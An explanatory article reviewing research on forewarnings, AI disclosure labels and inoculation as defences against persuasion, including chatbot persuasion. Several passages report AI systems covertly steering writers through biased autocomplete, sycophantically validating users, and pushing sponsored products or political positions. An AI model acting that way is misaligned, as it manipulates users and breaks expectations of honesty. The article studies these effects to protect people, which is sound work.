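# Why forewarning users often fails to protect them from AI persuasion

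## What is forewarning, and what would count as protection?

Forewarning means telling people, before a message reaches them, that it will try to persuade them, what position it will take, or both. Social psychologists have run experiments on it since the early 1960s, and the usual expectation is that forewarned people will be persuaded less. It now matters for AI because a short conversation with a chatbot can shift a person's political opinions. Lawmakers have started to rely on related notices. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

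Suppose two people see the same on-screen notice that the AI system they are about to use may try to change their minds. One will debate the death penalty with a chatbot. The other will write a short essay on it with a writing assistant, software that suggests words or sentences while a person writes. Someone has set up this assistant to favour one side.

The debater can use the notice to prepare for an opponent's case by counterarguing, which means thinking of reasons against a message while expecting or receiving it. The writer has no opponent to prepare for. Suggestions appear half a sentence at a time, the writer accepts some of them, and the finished essay looks like the writer's own reasoning. This is covert influence, meaning that the person does not recognise it as an attempt to persuade, or does not notice it at all. In a March 2026 experiment with biased autocomplete, most users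 did not notice the influence, as The Transmitter reported. A warning can help the writer only if it gets the writer to see, while accepting a convenient phrase, that the phrase is a push in one direction.

### Four notices that people call warnings

A notice of persuasive intent tells people that someone wants to change their minds, but not necessarily in which direction. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, a pair of meta-analyses of forewarning experiments, give a typical wording: "This message is designed to induce you to change your attitudes." In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, participants read a more recent version, which said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue.

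A notice of topic and position tells people what the message will argue, so they can prepare specific objections. Orchinik and Rand added such a notice to the general warning for some participants, telling them that the chatbot had instructions to make them agree with a particular statement, for example that the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. Someone who knows only that a talk will concern family ties doesn't know which claim to prepare against. Wood and Quinn analyse such topic-only notices separately.

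A disclosure label states a fact about the source or the system, such as "This chatbot is AI", and leaves any conclusion about motives to the reader. Labels can raise source salience, which is how prominent the source and its identity and interests are in a person's mind when they take in or recall the message. A banner that stays on screen throughout a conversation presumably raises salience more than a line of text at the start. Some labels also describe behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a banner telling users that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", a tendency called sycophancy. This banner falls between a label and a forewarning because it describes a habit of the system but doesn't mention any intent to persuade.

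In a debriefing, people learn after exposure that what they saw was biased or false. This is too late to help them resist the message, but it may help them undo its effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book and later learned which products were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by 3.2 percentage points in one condition and by 1.2 points in another.

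Inoculation goes further than any of these notices because it warns people of a coming attack on their views and also gives them a weakened form of that attack with an answer. The debater might read that the chatbot will probably claim that executions deter murder, followed by a short reply to that claim. This part of inoculation, which states an opposing argument or tactic and answers it in advance, is called refutational preemption. Wood and Quinn excluded inoculation studies from their analysis because the treatment contains information about the issue, so its effect is not that of a warning alone.

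### How an experiment measures persuasion

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers first ask people for their opinion, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some people to get a warning. Both groups receive the message and answer the question again. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the warning or from luck. Attitude change is how much the message changes a person's stated view, measured against people who did not receive it or against the person's own earlier answer.

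The two measures can give different results. Orchinik and Rand had the chatbot argue against the initial position of anyone who answered below 40 or above 60, and in a random direction for those in between. But people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without persuasion. Some of the movement towards the chatbot's position would probably have happened anyway, and Orchinik and Rand caution that the raw before-to-after change is not a clean estimate of persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still valid because both groups are subject to the same drift.

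Random assignment keeps groups comparable only as long as people stay in the study. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of unwarned participants dropped out after assignment, against 11.6% of those who got the most specific warning. If the warning had driven away the people most or least open to persuasion, the remaining groups would no longer have been comparable. The dropout gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and leaving out the group that got the most specific warning hardly changed the pooled result.

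Comparing warned people with unwarned people who get the same message shows the warning's effect, while comparing them with people who get no persuasive message shows how much influence remains despite the warning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) included a group that got no persuasive message. On immigration, some participants talked with a chatbot, others watched a human advocate on video, and a placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics. For the writer with the biased autocomplete, the equivalent comparison is someone who writes the same essay without suggestions.

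### A worked example

Suppose an experiment with invented numbers has three groups, and all of them start at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Message without warning | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Warning, then message | 50 | 56 | 6 |

The warning removed 4 of the 10 points, so a newspaper could fairly report either that it cut persuasion by 40% or that warned people still moved 6 points towards a position someone else had picked for them.

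Points on different scales aren't directly comparable, so researchers often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The result is an effect size called d. If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, the message alone has a d of 0.5. The d between warned and unwarned people is −0.2, with the minus sign showing that warned people's answers were further from the message's position. The d between warned people and people who got no message is 0.3.

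Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for researchers, instead recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature or putting it in everyday terms. For example, a d of 0.2 means that if we pick one warned and one unwarned person at random, the unwarned person will have ended up closer to the message's position about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

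Some papers report g, which is d with a correction for small samples. The correction multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people in the two groups. With 40 people it takes off about 2%, and with several hundred next to nothing. (Wood and Quinn use the letters the other way round, as older papers sometimes do.)

A different set of participants would have produced a somewhat different number. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. With 200 people in each group, the 4-point reduction in the example would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so the data fit both a warning that did almost nothing and one that removed most of the persuasive effect. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, if researchers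 computed such intervals again and again in sound studies, 95% of them would contain the true effect. This does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it, a distinction that trained researchers regularly miss.

Wood and Quinn's data allow both comparisons from the worked example. Warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people who received the same message, with an average d of −0.38 across 17 studies. Compared with people who received no message, they had still moved towards its position, by an average of 0.21 across seven studies. The two figures come from different sets of experiments, so they can't be added to calculate how much of a message's effect a warning removes. The second figure is also less certain. When Wood and Quinn allowed for real differences between the experiments, its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.61, which includes zero.

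### Thinking less of the source

With different invented numbers, the message might move both warned and unwarned people by 10 points. Afterwards, unwarned people rate their trust in the chatbot at 70 out of 100, and warned people rate theirs at 55. The warning has lowered trust, which may be useful, since people who distrust a chatbot may stop using it. But a researcher who asked only about trust would report that the warning succeeded, even though it did not protect people's opinions on the issue.

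A change in trust is a poor measure of a change in influence, because either can occur without the other. The sycophancy banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust in a flattering chatbot without reliably changing how far users believed they were in the right in a personal quarrel. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced attitude change, but trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop well within the range of chance.

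Even a warning that removed all 10 points might not be worth using if it made people reject sound arguments as readily as misleading ones. Discernment is the ability to resist misleading messages while still accepting accurate ones, and an experiment can test for it only by including both kinds. A warning that reduces the effect of both by 4 points has made people more sceptical in general, while one that reduces only the effect of the misleading message has made them more discerning. Orchinik and Rand leave that test to future work. Their result on trust is mildly encouraging, though trusting a technology in general is not the same as accepting a correct argument from it.

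### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Reports of these experiments rely heavily on the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the warning had no effect and every other assumption behind the analysis held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or lower.

With 100 people per group instead of 200, the warning in the worked example still removes exactly 4 points, but P rises from just under 0.05 to about 0.16, so the result is no longer significant. The confidence interval now runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points, from a warning that backfires slightly to one that removes nearly the whole effect. The smaller study is too imprecise to show whether the warning works or fails.

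The significance cut-off can also make two similar results look different. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points (P = 0.053), and the warning that also named the chatbot's position reduced it by 3.50 points (P = 0.046). A direct test found no significant difference between the two warnings (P = 0.86), but sorting them by significance would suggest that a warning has to name the position to work.

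This error is widespread. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten psychology journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect. The format of a result makes some difference to how people read it. In a review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) describe research in which 39% of Australian students read non-significant results as "no effect" when they saw significance tests, but only 13% did when they saw confidence intervals.

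Showing that a warning has no meaningful effect requires an equivalence test, which Halsey (2025) describes in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then checks whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set this threshold at 3.7 points before comparing a chatbot that carried an AI label with the same chatbot unlabelled. The estimated difference in persuasion was 0.06 points, and the interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, lay entirely within the limits, so they can reasonably say that the label made no meaningful difference in their experiment.

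Ibrahim and colleagues also set a threshold in advance, a d of 0.15, and their results were mixed. The sycophancy banner changed users' belief that they were in the right by −0.08, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.03. That interval includes zero, but it also includes reductions larger than 0.15, so the banner may still have a benefit large enough to matter. The evidence is firmer for users' willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A longer banner that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being had an interval from −0.12 to 0.09 on this measure, which rules out an improvement of 0.15.

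## When does a warning help people resist an ordinary persuasive message?

In 1969, after most of a decade of forewarning experiments, the psychologist William McGuire called the effect of announcing persuasive intent "frustratingly elusive", as Wood and Quinn recount. Some warned people had resisted the message, while others had shifted towards its position before hearing it. These mixed results seem to depend largely on when researchers ask for people's opinions. On average, warned people move towards the message's position before they hear it, but afterwards they agree with it less than people who heard it without a warning.

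### Why would a warning change anyone's opinion?

When a student who opposes a compulsory exam at the end of her degree learns that a speaker is about to argue for one, she may start thinking of counterarguments. She may also go over the reasons for her own view, which psychologists call bolstering. She then has objections ready when the speech begins and listens for weak points, so the arguments persuade her less. All this takes effort. To prepare, she has to know or guess what the speaker will argue, and she needs a few undistracted minutes and some reason to care. If she is told only that the speaker wants to change her mind, she can't prepare, but she can still listen more critically.

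Reactance would also lead the student to resist the speaker, but faster. According to a theory Jack Brehm published in 1966, people value their freedom to hold an opinion and push back when someone threatens it. The student would reject the speaker's case because he is trying to steer her, whatever he says about exams. If warnings work this way, announcing an intent to persuade should produce the most resistance, and it shouldn't matter much whether she has had time to think.

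McGuire and Millman proposed in 1965 that a warning can also move people towards the message's position before they hear it. Suppose the student hears that the speaker is an expert who has persuaded earlier audiences. She expects to be persuaded too, and changing her mind easily would make her feel gullible. So she moves partway towards the speaker's view beforehand, which leaves her less to change during the speech. This early agreement should be strongest when the message sounds hard to resist, and it should fade if someone cancels the speech.

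Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suspected that such people had moved to the middle of the scale only to look open-minded, not because they agreed with the speaker. It is hard to tell which happened, because researchers nearly always warn people about messages that oppose their views, so either motive would shift their answers in the same direction.

### Before the message arrives

Wood and Quinn pooled 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message. People who expected a message had already moved towards its position by an average d of 0.37 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.46). Most of these studies compared them with people who had received neither warning nor message, so the figure reflects the effect of expecting a message alone.

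Several details fit early agreement. The shift was large when the speaker was an expert (0.71 across 12 studies) and absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04 across three). When experimenters called off the message, little of the shift remained (0.08 across seven studies). A student who had truly come to support the exam would have no reason to change her mind back because the speaker had cancelled. *Self-esteem and consistency as determinants of anticipatory opinion change* (1970) also reports an experiment suggesting that warnings produce no early shift when people have no reason to think about their self-esteem.

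The expert result is hard to interpret, though, because studies with expert speakers also tended to describe the message as highly persuasive and to choose factual topics, such as how hard it would be to find a cure for cancer. Wood and Quinn could not separate these influences. McGuire and Millman expected little early agreement on factual questions, since nobody needs to feel gullible for yielding to facts, but Wood and Quinn found more early agreement on factual topics (0.78) than on matters of opinion (0.30). Either McGuire and Millman's account is wrong on this point or the expert speakers caused the difference.

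To test whether people were only moving to the middle, Wood and Quinn looked at warnings that named a topic without giving the speaker's position. People who received these warnings could still move to the middle, but they couldn't agree in advance with a position they didn't know. The warnings had an average effect of 0.11, which Wood and Quinn take as evidence that people agree in advance. But the figure comes from three studies with 129 people in total, and its interval, from −0.25 to 0.46, includes the 0.37 found in the full set. Cialdini's idea also has more support when people expect a conversation. In two experiments, those who were about to discuss an unimportant topic with someone who disagreed shifted by 0.87, compared with 0.29 for those who would answer in private, although the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.08).

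The drift towards the message disappears when people have a reason to think. Three experiments varied personal involvement, or how much the topic affected people's own lives. In two, students heard about a change in university policy, such as a tuition increase, that would take effect either immediately or in several years. The third grouped female high school students by how much they cared about the topic, for example whether to wait a year after school before marrying. Warned people with a stake in the issue moved away from the coming message (−0.31), while those without one hardly moved (0.07). Having people write down their thoughts after the warning also stopped the drift (−0.02 across four studies). Both results favour counterarguing and bolstering as explanations.

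### Once people have heard the message

After the message, however, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people (average d = −0.38), and 14 of the 17 separate estimates also showed resistance. Warned people still ended up closer to the message's position than people who got no message, by an average of 0.21, but the seven studies behind that average varied widely. In a 1986 experiment by the Japanese psychologist Hiromi Fukada, a warning reduced persuasion by 0.54 but left most of it in place, since warned people still ended up 0.85 closer to the message's position than people who had never seen it. In a 1971 experiment by Dean, Austin and Watts, warned people ended up 0.81 further away than people who had heard nothing.

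In 1998, William Benoit pooled 12 studies that measured opinions after the message and found an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance. This corresponds to a d of about 0.37, close to Wood and Quinn's figure. Wood and Quinn built on Benoit's set of studies, so the match is weaker confirmation than two independent reviews would provide. The reviews disagree about whether circumstances matter. Benoit reported that resistance was much the same across the conditions he examined, while Wood and Quinn found that their studies differed by far more than chance would explain. Wood and Quinn had more studies and separated the high-involvement and low-involvement groups within single experiments.

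The table gives Wood and Quinn's main results, with the number of studies in brackets. Positive values mean warned people were closer to the message's position than the comparison group was, and negative values mean they were further away.

| | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 (20) | −0.38 (17) |
| Topic affects people personally | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
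| Topic affects them little | 0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| People list their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| Another task distracts people after the warning | 0.60 (2) | 0.20 (3) |

The effect of a warning depends most on whether the issue affects people personally. In an experiment that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published in 1979, college students heard a message in favour of a new university policy, which would begin either soon or in the distant future. Among the 41 students who expected the policy to affect them, a warning of persuasive intent reduced persuasion by a d of 1.32. Among the 75 who didn't, the reduction was 0.17, which could easily be due to chance.

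The average of −0.92 probably overstates the effect. Two experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 1992 found reductions of 2.31 and 2.70 on involving topics, from comparisons of only 20 and 40 people. The other four experiments average about −0.6 for involving topics and close to zero for less involving ones, so the pattern remains but is weaker. Only the experiment by Dean, Austin and Watts found the opposite pattern. It compared two unrelated topics, the election of a disliked politician and annual chest X-rays, so its result may have more to do with those topics than with involvement.

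In 1977, Petty and Cacioppo examined the role of thinking more directly. They warned people of a message's topic and position and had them list their thoughts before it began. In the larger of their two experiments, 80 warned people who then heard the message ended up 0.74 further from the speaker's position than 40 people who had received neither warning nor message. The difference was almost the same in the smaller experiment, which compared 30 warned people with 15 others. Writing about the topic for several minutes may have contributed as much to this increased opposition as the warning did.

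When an unrelated task distracted people between the warning and the message, they resisted no more than unwarned people did. This is to be expected if resistance depends on counterarguing, since distracted people can't prepare objections. Distraction did not reduce the early drift towards the message, which suggests that early agreement takes little thought.

A delay between the warning and the message helped only people who cared about the topic. Across all the studies, it made no reliable difference. But in three experiments on topics that participants cared about, including limits on teenage driving and higher bus and subway fares, a delay of two to ten minutes increased resistance by 0.34 compared with no delay.

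A warning may also help people who are already worn out. Janssen, Fennis and Pruyn (2010), in *Forewarned is forearmed*, first had people use up some of their self-control. Those who then received a warning agreed to fewer requests and produced more counterarguments than equally tired people who received none. Janssen and colleagues' explanation is that warned people save their remaining self-control for the coming attempt. This assumes that self-control runs down with use, but large replication attempts have since found little evidence that it does.

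### Does announcing the intent to persuade provoke people?

Wood and Quinn doubted that reactance explains much. If it did, warning people that someone wants to change their minds should produce more resistance than telling them only the topic and position. After the message, the two kinds of warning had almost the same effect (−0.45 and −0.42). Before the message, people drifted further towards it when the warning mentioned intent as well as topic and position (0.42) than when it left intent out (0.22).

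However, those averages come from experiments with different timing. Four of the five studies that warned only of intent delivered the message immediately. Of the seven that gave only topic and position, four waited several minutes before the message and a fifth varied the delay. If a topic-and-position warning needs time to work and an intent warning doesn't, the averages could be equal even though the two warnings work differently.

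In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, Hass and Grady (1975) varied the timing and type of warning in one experiment. They warned people either ten minutes before a message or just before it began. Some people heard that the speaker wanted to persuade them, others heard his topic and position, and others heard only his topic. The warning about intent reduced persuasion with or without the wait, but the other two worked only when people had ten minutes to think. Hass and Grady concluded that warnings about intent and warnings about topic and position may work through different mechanisms. A student who knows that a speech will favour exams needs time to think of objections, while one who knows only that the speaker wants to change her mind can be on her guard at once.

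That fits reactance, but it also fits counterarguing that starts when the message does. Fukada's 1986 experiment gives some evidence for both. People warned of persuasive intent worried more about manipulation before the message arrived and also produced counterarguments while reading it. Annoyance at being a target may prompt people to look for objections.

The distraction studies are also inconclusive. All three that distracted people just before the message used topic-and-position warnings, which should depend most on preparation. Hass and Grady's delayed groups filled in a short questionnaire after the warning, which Wood and Quinn count as a distraction, and their resistance was still strong, at −0.76. Each group had only about 20 people, so this is weak evidence, but no study in this set tested whether distraction stops a pure intent warning from working. Wood and Quinn say that clear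 evidence on reactance will need new experiments, partly because few researchers had checked what their participants felt after the warning.

### Warnings that make people feel gullible

If people agree early because they fear looking gullible, a warning that stresses how easily they could be fooled might do harm. They may give in before they hear the message, reasoning that agreeing in advance doesn't count as being persuaded. Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, advise designers of fraud-prevention campaigns to point out the threat to people's opinions without threatening their self-image, get them to think about the specific issue, and reach them when nothing else is competing for their attention.

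The advice to make people think has good support in the experiments. The danger of stressing gullibility is less certain, because most of the evidence that warned people shift towards a message comes from opinions measured before they received it. Two studies in Wood and Quinn's collection measured opinions both before and after the message. In McGuire and Millman's study, participants who had heard how effective the speaker was moved towards the message by 0.24 before receiving it, but afterwards they were no more or less persuaded than unwarned people.

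The other study, by Hollander in 1974, concerned joining the Peace Corps, a topic of little interest to his first-year college students. His warning produced almost no early drift towards the message (0.07), but warned students later moved further towards it than unwarned ones (0.32). This is the largest effect in the wrong direction among the 17 studies, though it was significant only among women. A fear of looking gullible doesn't explain it well, because there was so little early drift. Hollander's explanation was that his students did not care enough about the topic to defend themselves.

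### Warnings that come after the message

People often learn only afterwards that someone was trying to persuade them. In 1964 Charles and Sara Kiesler compared a warning of persuasive intent given before a message with the same warning given afterwards. They expected the late warning to fail because of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. People warned early can relieve this discomfort by rejecting the message, but those who have already taken in the message find it easier to dismiss the warning. As they expected, the late warning had no effect, while the early one reduced persuasion by 0.61, by Wood and Quinn's calculation.

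Fukada (1999), in *Effect of afterwarning on persuasion and its mediating mechanism*, suspected that the Kieslers' procedure had produced this result. The Kieslers had asked for opinions directly after the late warning, which left participants no time to reconsider the message and find fault with it. A 1992 experiment by Fukada and a colleague had the same flaw, and there the late warning even increased persuasion.

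Fukada had students read a magazine article arguing that Japanese universities should grade more strictly. Some then read that its author had been trying to win them over, and some waited five minutes before giving their opinions. The article persuaded nobody, warned or not, so the experiment could not show whether a warning given after the message reduces persuasion. But after the wait, warned students listed more objections to the article than unwarned students.

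For a second experiment, Fukada revised the article, which now persuaded readers, and recruited 170 female students. After the late warning, or no warning, some students spent ten minutes writing down their thoughts about the article while others solved puzzles. The warning helped the puzzle-solvers, although Fukada had expected it to help those who wrote. Students rated their agreement that universities grade too leniently on a seven-point scale. Puzzle-solvers averaged 4.85 without the warning and 4.00 with it, compared with 3.06 for students who had read an unrelated article, so the warning removed nearly half of the article's effect. Those who wrote down their thoughts averaged 4.43 without the warning and 4.25 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

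Fukada found this hard to explain. Warned writers raised an average of 2.88 objections, against 1.74 for unwarned writers, but they also had an average of 2.74 favourable thoughts, which may have cancelled out the objections. Warned puzzle-solvers trusted the author less and may simply have discounted the article. The difference between puzzle-solvers and writers was not quite significant, and the warning had no clear effect on whether either group thought universities *should* grade more strictly. A late warning can apparently undo some persuasion, at least when people know which message it refers to, but these experiments don't establish when it will.

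### One message, a known speaker and a few minutes

Most of this evidence is old and comes from small experiments. Eleven of the 17 studies of opinions after the message date from before 1980. The 17 studies compared 95 people on average, and with that number a true effect of 0.38 would reach significance slightly less than half the time. Eight of them found a significant effect, which is about as many as one would expect. One experiment on early agreement, *Anticipatory attitude change as a function of self-esteem and issue familiarity*, had only 38 students and divided them by level of self-esteem. Small studies can inflate an average if researchers publish only the successful ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant difference between published and unpublished reports, but with so few studies they could easily have missed one.

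The experiments also share features that make resistance easier. People typically received a single message, such as a speech or an article, with a clear beginning and end. In 11 of the 17 studies, they also knew whether it came from an expert or a peer. Afterward, they gave their opinion on the topic of the warning, and they weren't expected to notice the persuasion for themselves.

Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning, and researchers usually measured opinions in the same session. Only one experiment had usable measurements from two weeks after the message, and Wood and Quinn left those out because they had no others to combine them with.

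## What does answering an argument in advance add to a warning?

A warned person still has to come up with her own objections, which takes time and some interest in the topic. Inoculation gives her a reply in advance, so she has to come up with fewer herself.

In a 2017 experiment, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues tested a warning with and without an advance reply to a misleading argument about climate change. They told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. People who read only this raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain vanished among people who then saw a petition on which more than 31,000 supposed scientists denied human-caused warming. Warning people beforehand that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain. Adding facts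 about the petition, such as that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science, preserved about two thirds.

The reply therefore roughly doubled the protection. But this was a favourable case, because people read a reply to a particular petition moments before they saw the petition itself. Outside an experiment, people rarely know which argument is coming or when.

### Why an unchallenged belief is easy to attack

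Inoculation theory began with William McGuire's work on cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone questions them. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) used four truisms about health, including that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. McGuire assumed that people protect such beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. This keeps people confident but gives them no practice in defending the beliefs, so the first strong attack weakens those beliefs considerably. He compared the beliefs to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy until the first infection. A vaccine would have exposed that person to a weakened virus and stimulated the body's defences.

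The treatment has two parts, threat and refutational preemption. Threat is the realisation that a belief is open to attack, which motivates people to prepare a defence. An explicit warning can produce it, but so can an unexpected counterargument. Refutational preemption gives people material for that defence by presenting an opposing argument and refuting it. McGuire's students, for instance, read that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and then read a detailed explanation of why this was wrong.

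McGuire also expected people who had read a refutation to look for more support for their belief on their own. If they do, inoculation should protect them even against arguments the refutation didn't answer; otherwise, it should help only against the ones it did.

### Supporting arguments and refuted attacks

McGuire and Papageorgis (1961), in *The relative efficacy of various types of prior belief-defense in producing immunity*, compared giving people reasons for a belief with refuting arguments against it in advance. Some students received arguments in favour of a truism, and others received arguments against it along with refutations. A few days later, they read a strong attack on the truism. Students who had seen the refuted counterarguments changed their minds less than those who had seen only supporting arguments or those who had received no defence.

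That attack used the same arguments the students had already seen refuted. In a second experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire also tried new arguments. The refutations still gave considerable protection, though less than against familiar arguments.

McGuire then tested both kinds of defence in a single session with 168 students at the University of Illinois. He presented it as a test of analytic thinking and had students underline the most important clause in each paragraph, so they had no warning that anyone wanted to persuade them. For defences given before the attack, the table shows how strongly students believed the truisms afterwards, on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 with an attack but no defence.

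| Defence before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting arguments only | n/a | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutations alone protected students almost completely against the arguments they had seen refuted, but not at all against new ones. McGuire attributed the lack of protection against new arguments to timing, because the two earlier experiments that had found such protection had left two days or a week between the defence and the attack. People who have never had to defend a belief may need that time to find reasons for it. When he also gave students supporting arguments, so that they didn't have to find their own, they resisted new arguments nearly as well as familiar ones.

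Supporting arguments alone raised belief to 13.48 when no attack followed, more than any other defence, but did little to protect that belief from attack. A researcher who measured only how convinced people were after the treatment would therefore have chosen the wrong defence.

Defences also worked about as well after the attack as before it. This result is more encouraging for debriefing than the Kieslers' failed late warning, perhaps because these students received answers to the arguments rather than a notice about the author's intent. But the students gave their opinions in the same session, when the last thing they had read on the topic supported their original belief, and that alone may have helped.

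In a 1962 experiment, McGuire and Papageorgis gave students defences of their beliefs and explicitly warned them that someone would attack those beliefs. The warning made the defences more effective, and it helped supporting arguments more than refutations of opposing arguments. This fits McGuire's theory, in which a refutation already shows people that others dispute their belief, so a warning adds less. People who read only supporting arguments may see no need for them until they hear that an attack is coming.

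### Does the original result hold up?

Nobody directly repeated the first experiment for six decades, although McGuire had deposited his materials in a public archive. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) did so in *Sixty Years Later*, with 679 Dutch students. They used one of the original truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics, and a new one, that investing in education is important. Students read a refutational essay, a supportive essay or nothing, and two to seven days later they read an attack on the truism.

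Belief fell by 1.40 points on the 15-point scale among inoculated students, compared with 2.22 among students who had read no essay and 2.40 among those who had read the supportive one. The difference between inoculated and untreated students was about d = 0.42. (Fransen and colleagues report f, which is half of d for two groups.) They conservatively estimate d at about 0.86 for the same comparison in the original experiment, so the effect was roughly half its original size.

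These figures measure how far belief fell after the treatment, but the groups' beliefs already differed before the attack. The supportive essay had raised belief slightly, and the refutational essay had lowered it, perhaps by introducing students to objections they hadn't considered. After the attack, belief averaged 11.51 in the refutational group, 10.97 in the supportive group and 10.91 in the untreated group. Measured this way, the refutational essay's advantage over the supportive essay is 0.54 points rather than 1.00. The smaller figure is more useful for someone who wants to know what people will believe in the end.

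Fransen and colleagues also excluded 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after the first session. The refutational essay may have pushed some students below 10, so excluding them could have made the inoculated group look slightly more resistant than it was.

Inoculation helped more on education than on antibiotics. On education, inoculated students lost 1.74 points and untreated students lost 3.04. On antibiotics, the losses were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The antibiotics texts were more than 60 years old and may no longer have convinced anyone. Truisms are also harder to find than they used to be. In a pilot test with 56 students, none of McGuire's original beliefs reached the average of 13 out of 15 that Fransen and colleagues required of a truism.

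### Which parts of the theory hold up across studies?

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 comparisons from inoculation research. Inoculated people resisted a later attack better than untreated people (average d = 0.43) and better than people who had received supporting arguments (average d = 0.22). The second comparison is the stricter test of McGuire's theory, but Fransen and colleagues note that only about half of the studies included it. The averages exclude McGuire's experiments because he reported too few statistics.

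Refutations protected people about as well against new arguments as against the arguments the refutations had answered. This supports the idea that inoculation prompts people to build further defences. It also fits McGuire's account of timing, since later researchers have usually left time between the treatment and the attack.

Banas and Rains found less support for other predictions. Treatments that made people feel more threatened did not produce more resistance, although threat is supposed to drive the process. Greater involvement in the topic made no reliable difference, whereas Wood and Quinn found that it was the most important influence on the effects of warnings. Banas and Rains also did not find the predicted pattern over time, in which protection grows as people gather arguments and later fades.

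The weak result for threat could mean that researchers measure it badly, or that nearly every treatment produces enough of it. But a refutation may also work because it gives people a good answer. A more recent experiment on anti-vaccine conspiracy theories also suggests this. *Re-examining the effect of inoculation messages on anti-vaccine conspiracy attitudes* notes that the experiment's messages increased resistance without increasing the threat that is meant to motivate people to defend their beliefs.

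Experiments that test both treatments on the same people and topics, like the one on the climate petition, are a better guide to what a refutation adds to a warning than averages from separate studies. The averages suggest that it adds almost nothing, since Wood and Quinn found a d of 0.38 for warnings alone, but the two figures come from different kinds of studies. Wood and Quinn's warnings came shortly before the message, while inoculation researchers often wait days or weeks, and their participants may not remember a warning by then.

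### From particular arguments to manipulation techniques

To refute an argument in advance, someone has to know what it will be. That was easy for McGuire, who wrote the attacks himself. It is much harder for a health agency that expects hundreds of different false claims about a vaccine, most of which nobody has made up yet. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have therefore taught people to recognise manipulation techniques, which recur across topics. (Others have aimed at the source, by telling people in advance why a speaker does not deserve their trust.)

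The best-known example is *Bad News*, an online game that Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden released in 2018. The player runs a fake news outlet and gains followers with tricks such as impersonating an official account, spreading a conspiracy theory or stirring up anger. The player's own harmless attempts at manipulation are the weakened attack, in McGuire's terms. But the game takes about 15 minutes, so mostly people already interested in the subject will play it.

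In 2022, Roozenbeek and colleagues made a series of videos, each about 90 seconds long and on a single manipulation technique, such as scapegoating or the false dilemma, which presents two options as if they were the only ones. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains the technique and shows it in a humorous example with no political content. The researchers ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube and gave viewers a one-question quiz within a day. Viewers recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than people who had not seen a video.

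Fransen and colleagues argue that teaching people to spot manipulation techniques is no longer the process McGuire described. The students in his experiments read about a belief they already held and came away with reasons to keep it. Someone who has watched a video about scapegoating has learned to spot scapegoating, but has no more reason than before to believe that vaccines are safe. Recognising a trick might not be enough to resist it, because people can know that a message is misleading and still be influenced by it. If that is right, researchers can learn little about attitude change from a quiz on techniques.

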